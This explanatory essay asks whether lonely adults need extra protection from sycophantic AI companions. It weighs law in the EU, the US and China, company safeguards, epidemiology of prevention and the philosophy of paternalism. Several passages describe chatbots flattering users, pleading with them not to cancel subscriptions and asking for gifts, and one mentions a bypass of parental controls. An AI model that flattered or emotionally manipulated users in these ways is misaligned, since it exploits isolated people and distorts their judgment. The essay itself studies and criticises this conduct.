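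Some lonely people are covered for reasons other than loneliness. A lonely 80-year-old may be protected because of her age, a man with a lasting depressive illness because of a disability, and a newly arrived refugee because of his migration status. None of these grounds applies to a 40-year-old with a job, a flat and no friends. Even for the other three, an assistant that merely agreed too much would probably not break the rule, because the small drop in satisfaction with social contacts in the three-week trial would be hard to present as significant harm to any one person.

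The older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive may be more useful to lonely adults. Courts normally assess a sales practice by its effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and careful. But under Article 5(3), they use the average member of a vulnerable group instead if the practice is likely to distort the decisions of only that group and the trader could reasonably foresee it. The article lists "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity" as sources of vulnerability. Under the Commission's 2021 guidance, this list is not exhaustive, and vulnerability can depend on a person's circumstances.

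If a companion chatbot displayed pleas to stay whenever users tried to cancel a subscription, most people might ignore them, while many isolated users would keep paying. A lawyer could argue that isolated users are an identifiable group and that the company could foresee the effect because it knows what they have told the chatbot. The argument would be much weaker if the chatbot's messages only persuaded someone to stop speaking to his sister, because the directive concerns people's decisions as consumers.

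In February 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered the company behind Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. But when it fined the company €5 million in 2025, the violations concerned the legal basis for processing data, transparency and the lack of effective age checks. The authority did not have to show that Replika had harmed lonely people to establish any of these violations.

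### China's rules on emotional dependence

China has proposed safeguards that respond to users' dependence on AI. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with users emotionally. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. They would also have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. These details come from the draft and may differ from the final rules.

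The draft would also require providers to have a person take over the conversation and to contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user explicitly mentioned suicide. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use a chatbot for emotional companionship. Providers would have to encourage older users to name an emergency contact, and could not offer them a chatbot that imitated their relatives.

An isolated adult who had become dependent on a chatbot could therefore get help before a crisis. But to find that person, the provider would have to monitor every user's feelings, and inferences about feelings are far less reliable than a date of birth. Contacting a user's family may also endanger the user if the family is causing the distress. The draft does not solve either problem.

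### How the safeguards compare

The table lists the main measures. The American laws and the European rules apply only to users or services within their territory.

| Rule or measure | Trigger | Duty or action | Who is covered | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York companion law | none | notice at the start and every three hours | all users | no direct evaluation; AI labels did not reduce sycophancy's influence in experiments |
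| California SB 243, crisis rule | suicidal expression | referral to a crisis service | all users | first annual reports due from July 2027 |
| California SB 243, minors | known age | break reminders, limits on sexual content | known minors | no published evaluation |
| Washington HB 2225, manipulation rule | age | no manipulative engagement techniques | minors | in force from January 2027 |
| GUARD Act (bill) | age | no AI companions | minors | not in force |
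| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | age, disability, social or economic situation | no exploitation that causes significant harm | listed groups | no published evaluation |
| EU unfair practices directive | foreseeable vulnerability | stricter test of sales practices | vulnerable consumers | not tested on agreeable chatbots |
| China's draft rules | age, distress, dependence | reminders, intervention, human takeover | depends on the trigger | no published evaluation |
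| Character.AI | age | no open-ended chat | under-18s | no published follow-up of teenagers |
| OpenAI parental controls and age prediction | linked account or predicted age | stricter content, parental settings | teenagers and suspected minors | a tester bypassed the parental controls |
| OpenAI distress routing and model update | signs of distress | a more careful model and replies | all users | fewer bad replies in the company's own tests |

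### What an isolated adult gets

Outside China's proposed rules, almost none of these safeguards depend on whether a user is isolated. For example, a 45-year-old man who lives alone, talks to an AI companion for four hours every evening and has never mentioned suicide gets two notices in New York that he isn't talking to a human. In California, SB 243 requires none for him unless the app could mislead him into thinking it is human. In the EU, he falls outside Article 5(1)(b) unless he has a disability or belongs to another group it covers. Age prediction affects him only if it misclassifies him as a teenager.

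A lonely 16-year-old with the same habits could not use open-ended chat on Character.AI or talk to Meta's characters. From January 2027, Washington's law would also restrict a companion chatbot from asking her for gifts to keep their relationship going. That restriction would not protect the man, although general consumer law might if the request was deceptive.

The man does benefit from improvements that companies make for everyone. ChatGPT suggests breaks during long sessions, and OpenAI now tests its models for replies that encourage emotional reliance. Claude has become less sycophantic about relationships, which helps him if he uses it, even if no one knows that he lives alone.

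## Should some adults get more protection than others?

Extra protection for a man who lives alone and talks to an AI companion all evening would have to prevent enough harm to outweigh its drawbacks. It would also have to respect his right to run his own life, including spending his evenings in ways other people think foolish.

### Many people at low risk or a few at high risk

Protecting the most vulnerable people is not always the best way to prevent harm. In *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose compared two ways of preventing disease: finding and treating only the people most likely to fall ill (a high-risk strategy), and slightly lowering everybody's risk (a population strategy). He pointed out that many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. In one example, the risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome was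 at least 13 per 1,000 births for mothers aged 40 or over, and only 0.7 per 1,000 for mothers under 30. But mothers under 30 had so many more babies that they accounted for 51% of cases, compared with 13% for those aged 40 or over.

The same can happen with a chatbot. Suppose an assistant has a million users, and 2% of them are at high risk of serious harm. The table compares a universal safeguard, which cuts everyone's risk by 20%, with a targeted one, which reaches 70% of the high-risk group and cuts their risk by 60%.

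| | If the high-risk group has a 5% risk | If it has a 30% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cases among 20,000 high-risk users | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Cases among 980,000 others, at 0.3% risk | 2,940 | 2,940 |
| Cases the universal safeguard prevents | 788 | 1,788 |
| Cases the targeted safeguard prevents | 420 | 2,520 |

If the high-risk group's risk is 5%, the universal safeguard prevents nearly twice as many cases as the targeted one, although it does much less for each high-risk person it reaches. If the group's risk is 30%, the targeted safeguard prevents more. The targeted safeguard prevents 42% of the cases in the high-risk group (70% × 60%), so it beats a 20% cut for everyone once that group accounts for more than about 48% of all cases, which happens here when the group's risk exceeds 13%. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* also says that, for disease, the high-risk approach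 can be more efficient when many of the cases arise in the high-risk group.

Nobody has measured these risks for chatbots, and they probably differ from one harm to another. Sycophancy made ordinary adults surer that they were right in a quarrel, so most of the damage to everyday relationships may occur among people who wouldn't be considered vulnerable. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* gives the similar example of alcohol, where moderate drinkers cause most of the total harm because there are so many of them. Psychosis is probably concentrated in a smaller group, but a targeted safeguard works only if the company can find the people at risk, and many of the known patients had no earlier diagnosis.

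A company can also use both safeguards. If the targeted one still prevents 42% of the cases that remain in the high-risk group, the two together prevent 1,124 cases in the 5% example. Rose thought the two strategies were usually compatible. This total depends on people at high risk responding to the safeguard, and *The High-benefit Approach* warns that in medicine the people at high risk are not always the ones who benefit.

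### What a universal safeguard costs everyone else

In the 5% example, the universal safeguard covers 999,212 people whom it doesn't save from harm, and even a tiny downside for each of them can add up. Suppose preventing one case is worth 1,000 points, and a safeguard makes replies slightly more discouraging for everyone it covers.

| Cost to each person covered | Net gain, universal | Net gain, targeted |
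|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 688,000 | 418,600 |
| 0.5 points | 288,000 | 413,000 |

The targeted safeguard looks better at the higher cost because it covers only 14,000 people. In practice, it would also cover people the company flagged by mistake, which would reduce its advantage.

Rare side effects are a more serious problem. Rose described a trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in which fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 a year, yet the drug seems to have killed more people than it saved. The universal safeguard in the example prevents 788 cases among a million users. A side effect as serious as those cases, affecting one user in 1,000, would harm 1,000 people and more than cancel the benefit. *Combating Disease Mongering* argues that doctors accepted Rose's case for treating whole populations but forgot his warnings about it.

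Rose worried less about measures that remove a harmful exposure, such as smoking, than about measures that add something new, such as a drug. Training an assistant to be less sycophantic is closer to removing an exposure, because it removes a fault that training often made worse, while pop-up warnings and lockouts are closer to adding something new. But a developer can overcorrect. If a woman says that her partner has threatened her, an assistant trained to question one-sided accounts might ask whether she has considered his point of view. Training should remove unwarranted agreement but leave the assistant willing to believe people when there is good reason to.

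Another of Rose's arguments explains why research on vulnerable users can miss the main cause of harm. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, he wrote, studies comparing sick and healthy people would lead us to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Similarly, if every popular assistant were equally sycophantic, comparing users could show who was most susceptible but not that sycophancy was hurting them. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* describes an "individualising pull" in prevention, which draws attention and resources towards high-risk individuals.

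### What may an adult choose?

If the man knows that his companion flatters him and still wants to keep it, protecting him against his will is paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the word for treating people in a way they would prefer not to be treated, when the only justification given is that it is better for them.

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. In *Paternalism*, Dworkin finds two arguments behind this rule. The first is that interference usually makes people worse off, since they tend to know their own interests best. The second is that choosing for oneself is valuable even when the choice is bad. Dworkin thinks the first argument creates only a presumption against interference, because officials sometimes know better.

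Legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar objection in The New York Review of Books. He writes that people tend to be too optimistic about their own risks, so outsiders may know the odds better than they do. This is a good reply to Mill about smoking, where the odds are well known. It is weaker for chatbots because, although users underestimate a chatbot's influence on them, nobody yet knows how likely a year with a sycophantic companion is to harm a lonely man.

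Mill allowed an exception for someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, we may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, Mill thought we should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think clearly.

Joel Feinberg built on this exception in *Harm to Self* (1986). Arneson's *Paternalism* (1998) defines soft paternalism as the view that interference for a person's own good is permissible only when the person's choice is not substantially voluntary. Hard paternalism permits interference even when the choice is substantially voluntary. Feinberg accepted only the soft kind. He also argued that we should demand more evidence that a choice is voluntary when the possible harm is more serious or harder to undo.

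Feinberg's sliding scale can justify intervening in one of a person's choices but not another. If the man chooses a flattering companion after reading a plain description of how it works, the likely harm is modest and he can stop tomorrow, so others should leave him alone. If he has hardly slept for a week and is about to transfer his savings to a company that he and the chatbot invented last night, he may not be choosing voluntarily, and he may never get the money back. Delaying him until he has slept and talked to someone is soft paternalism. *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws* says that soft paternalism is no longer very controversial in theory but is often difficult in practice. An assistant would have to judge the man's state of mind from text alone.

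Loneliness by itself doesn't make a choice involuntary. A lonely man may have fewer attractive ways to spend an evening, but he can still understand his options and choose between them. If bad alternatives justified overriding someone's choice, they would also justify overriding many decisions that poor people make about work and housing. His lack of good alternatives is a better reason to offer him more of them. It's also a reason to watch the company that provides the assistant closely, because people with few alternatives are easier to exploit.

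### Helping some people without burdening the rest

Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, proposed a compromise called asymmetric paternalism, which looks for policies that greatly help people who make mistakes and cost everyone else little or nothing. If a share $p$ of people would make the mistake, the policy gives each of them a benefit $B$, and it costs each of the others $C$, it does more good than harm when

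$$pB > (1-p)C$$

leaving aside the cost of running it and any effect on company profits. If 2% of users would make a serious mistake, the cost to each of the others has to be less than about one forty-ninth of the benefit. A default setting that users can change in a few seconds could easily pass this test, as could a short cooling-off period before a large purchase from a companion app. A ban on companions would probably fail it.

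Korobkin (2009) explains in *Libertarian Welfarism* that a government can't practically set a different airbag rule for each buyer, so a rule that saves some people will force others to pay for airbags when they would rather spend the money on a trip. A chatbot company might avoid this problem by varying its product between users, but it would have to learn which users need protecting, and some of them will not want it to know.

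### Does limiting a company restrict its users?

Many proposals would limit what companies can do to users. For example, a state could extend Washington's ban on chatbots asking minors for gifts so that it covers adults too. Supporters can say that such a rule is not paternalistic, because it leaves users free to do whatever they like.

The strength of that reply depends on what the company is doing. It holds for a chatbot that claims to be a real woman, because nobody can consent to a deception they don't know about. Stopping the deception protects one party from another, as a law against fraud does. The reply is also fairly convincing when a companion chatbot pleads with people not to cancel a subscription. Hardly anyone subscribes to hear those pleas, so few users would object to losing them.

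The reply fails when informed users want what the rule removes. Suppose a law forbids companies to sell adults an AI companion that always takes their side. The law restricts only the companies, but adults who want such a companion can no longer buy one, and the law's purpose is to protect them. Dworkin calls this impure paternalism, because it restricts some people in order to protect others. He contrasts a ban on making cigarettes with a ban on polluting the air, because smokers choose to smoke but people can't choose whether to breathe polluted air.

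Such a law can still be justified on other grounds. People may not want to help enforce wicked contracts, whatever they think of paternalism, according to Pomona College course notes on Dworkin's essay. On that ground, a court could refuse to make a lonely customer pay for gifts that a chatbot had begged for, but this would not justify taking away a free chatbot that the customer enjoys. Mill himself thought that alcohol sellers' interest in promoting drunkenness justified some restrictions on them. A company that earns more the longer people chat has a similar interest, and a law can address that directly, for example by banning pay schemes or training rewards that depend on hours of use.

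### Responsibility for vulnerable people

The debate about paternalism concerns when we may interfere with people. Philosophers who write about vulnerability ask what we owe them, and they disagree about whether to single out particular groups.

Robert Goodin argues in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that people have a special responsibility for those whose interests depend heavily on their actions. On this view, a person is always vulnerable to someone in particular, in some particular respect. A man who has only his chatbot to talk to depends more on the company that makes it than someone with close friends does, so the company owes him more care. This supports extra protection for him, but it also gives the company a duty not to abandon him suddenly.

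Martha Fineman's "The Vulnerable Subject" (2008) treats vulnerability as a normal part of human life, because everyone has a body that can fail and relies on other people and institutions. She objects to using it as a label for particular groups and favours institutions that protect everybody. Her approach fits the evidence that sycophancy affects ordinary adults, but it is less helpful for deciding who should be first to get scarce help, such as time with a human crisis counsellor.

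Florencia Luna's "Elucidating the Concept of Vulnerability: Layers Not Labels" (2009) offers a way to combine these ideas. Luna thinks that people have several layers of vulnerability, which depend on their circumstances and can be removed one at a time. For example, a recently widowed woman might have lost her main confidant, moved to a town where she knows nobody, and started using an assistant that agrees with her suspicions about her daughter. Looking at these layers helps identify what to do in a way that calling her "a vulnerable user" doesn't. The developer can remove the assistant's sycophancy without knowing about her husband's death, and a local choir would do more about her isolation than any software setting.

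Some attempts to protect people make them more vulnerable. Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds call this a form of pathogenic vulnerability in *Vulnerability* (2014), an essay collection they edited. For example, a company might notice that a user depends on an AI companion and close her account, leaving her with nobody to talk to that night.

### Labels, records and mistakes

A safeguard that singles people out can also shame them and lead others to take them less seriously. A lonely person may already be ashamed of being lonely. If an app moves him to a special mode, he may feel that the company doubts his judgement too. He may then hide how he feels, from the chatbot and perhaps from people who could help. If he complains that the mode is useless, the company may take his complaint as another sign that he needs it.

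The objection about surveillance is even stronger. To protect lonely people from exploitation, a company would have to make a list of them, and anyone who wanted to exploit them would need the same list. Even if the company's current owner never misused it, a later one could.

Mistakes would also be common, as the loneliness detector showed. Rose found prediction difficult even in medicine, where doctors can measure blood pressure and cholesterol. In a British heart disease study, the 15% of men with risk factors had only 32% of the heart attacks, so most attacks struck men outside that group.

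These are good reasons not to infer that a user is lonely and secretly act on it. They aren't reasons against making the assistant better for everyone, and they are only weak reasons against safeguards that users choose for themselves.

### When a companion changes or disappears

Isolated people may also lose something they value when a companion app is restricted. In February 2023, the company behind Replika removed sexual role-play from its companions worldwide after the Italian data protection authority took action. A companion that had flirted with its user the day before now replied with a request to change the subject. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,072 Reddit posts from before the change with 9,721 from after it. Negative posts rose from about a quarter of the daily total to more than a third. Posts that mentioned mental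 health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%).

The change clearly upset people, but the rise in mental health posts is a rough measure. People who are upset post more, and a word search can't measure how ill somebody is. In March, the company let users who had signed up before February restore their old companions. De Freitas and colleagues tested this remedy by asking 320 companion app users to imagine an update. When the update made the companion cold, people expected to mourn less if they could go back to the old version (39.0 points out of 100, versus 50.6). But when the update changed nothing, the option to go back raised expected mourning from 8.5 to 16.2, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change.

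GPT-4o's retirement is more relevant to sycophancy, because the model was known for flattery and many people loved it. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, brought it back after protests, and retired it in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI had presented lower emotional reliance among users as one of GPT-5's improvements, but the switch was also an ordinary product upgrade.

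Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the first protest. In about 27% of them, users expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and in 13% they said their work depended on it. Some users called it a friend who had died. Others objected mainly to having no say, and one compared the company to a "tyrant parent" who takes away a child's plate. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7% compared with 14.9%). The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show how the most vocal users felt, not how users felt in general.

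Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison, in *Disrupted Companionship*. They found 30 cases in which a company changed or closed an AI companion, half of them at least partly for safety or regulatory reasons. For 19 of these, they used language classifiers to track distress in about seven million Reddit posts and comments. When a change took effect, the odds that a message expressed anxiety rose by about 10%. The odds of suicidal expression rose by about 12%, but its 95% interval includes the possibility of no change.

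Loneliness rose more after a change when the company gave no practical help, such as a way to export old chats or keep using the previous model. The difference was about 49%, with a wide interval of roughly 7% to 108%. Do and colleagues did not find that changes affecting minors or people with health problems caused more distress, but few of the changes affected those groups, and they did not treat lonely adults as a separate group. They also included most changes only if users had reacted badly, so a typical update probably causes less distress.

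China has since provided a national example. Its final companion rules, issued in April 2026, took effect on July 15. They prohibit companies from inducing emotional dependence and also cover notice before closure, copies of users' data and appeals. Several large companies responded by restricting or closing user-created characters, though the rules did not require this. Others adjusted their services and kept them running.

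In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 89 discussions of the change on the Chinese social network RedNote. Some users said they had turned to AI because they had no other emotional support, so taking it away left them with even less. Many tried to rebuild their companions elsewhere, but a companion rebuilt from a copied chat history often felt like a stranger. Users complained of "one-size-fits-all" limits, but some would have accepted identity checks, fees or time reminders if they could have kept their companions.

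Grief doesn't prove that a companion was good for someone. People also suffer when they give up cigarettes or leave a bad relationship, and may be better off a year later. Do and colleagues followed each community for only two weeks after a change, too short a time to tell whether this happened. But nobody has shown that these users ended up better off, and their distress was real and partly avoidable. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that people's reactions depend on whether they think the loss is final and whom they hold responsible. A company that has good reason to withdraw a companion can at least give notice, let people save their conversations and offer a gradual transition.

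### Five ways to protect adults

A company or a lawmaker has at least five options for protecting adults, and they have very different costs when they go wrong.

| Option | Evidence | Cost of a mistake | Consent | How easily can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sycophancy for everyone | sycophancy affects ordinary adults; long-term benefit of reducing it unknown | small for each person, but affects everyone | companies rarely ask | only if the old version stays available |
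| Settings that users choose | many people prefer agreement | people who need the setting may not use it | strong, if the choice is clear | at any time |
| Self-exclusion | familiar from gambling; untested for chatbots | may cut off support that someone later needs | strong at first | only after a delay |
| Mild responses to signs of distress | better replies in company tests; effect on users unknown | low, if the response is brief | little | usually easy to ignore |
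| Imposed limits | no proven benefit for isolated adults; some distress after losses | high | none | only through an appeal |

The strongest case is for making assistants less sycophantic for everyone, because this helps heavy users without the company having to identify them. However, the GPT-4o protests show that people may feel a change of personality as a loss even when the new model gives better advice. Developers should therefore reduce unwarranted agreement while keeping as much as they can of the tone, memory and habits that users recognise.

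Letting people choose their settings respects their wishes, but on its own it would protect few of those who prefer a flattering chatbot. The default matters more. A frank default fits asymmetric paternalism because an adult who wants a devoted fictional admirer can still choose one after a plain explanation. That choice needn't apply to everything the chatbot does. A user can enjoy having an admirer praise his poems without agreeing that it should also praise a plan to stop taking his medication.

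Self-exclusion suits people who can see the problem but don't trust themselves late at night. In Great Britain, gamblers can use GAMSTOP, a free scheme, to block themselves from all licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years, and they can't cancel the block early. A chatbot version could let someone block romantic role-play for a month, or all chat after midnight, and require a wait of a few days before they could loosen the limit. It should leave ordinary tasks and crisis information available, since people need an assistant for work and a complete block could remove someone's only source of support. Self-exclusion won't reach people who see nothing wrong, and determined users can switch to another app.

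The case for treating adults differently is strongest for mild responses to signs of distress, since a false alarm usually does little harm. But users may not find a response as mild as the company does. For example, Wu reports that OpenAI's rerouting of emotional conversations could change the model halfway through a chat, regardless of which one the user had picked. Someone confiding in a familiar companion may feel rejected if it suddenly sounds like a different person. It would be better to improve the answer within the same conversation and explain any change openly.

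Imposing limits on competent adults requires much stronger evidence. Legal scholar Thaddeus Pope sets seven conditions for justified hard paternalism, including strong evidence, a significant harm to prevent and the lack of a morally better alternative that restricts people less. A daily time limit for lonely adults currently fails at least two of these, because researchers haven't shown that the same use harms lonely people more and companies haven't yet properly tried gentler measures. Better evidence could change this. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein accepts that even people who normally prefer nudges might support mandates when the evidence is very strong, with seat belts as a possible case.

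A temporary limit could be soft paternalism when an adult can't currently make a voluntary choice, for example during a manic episode or because of severe dementia. But a company can rarely confirm this from chat logs, so any limit stronger than a short delay should depend on the judgment of someone who knows the person's condition, such as a doctor or a legal guardian. The limit should end when the person recovers, and they should be able to challenge it before then.
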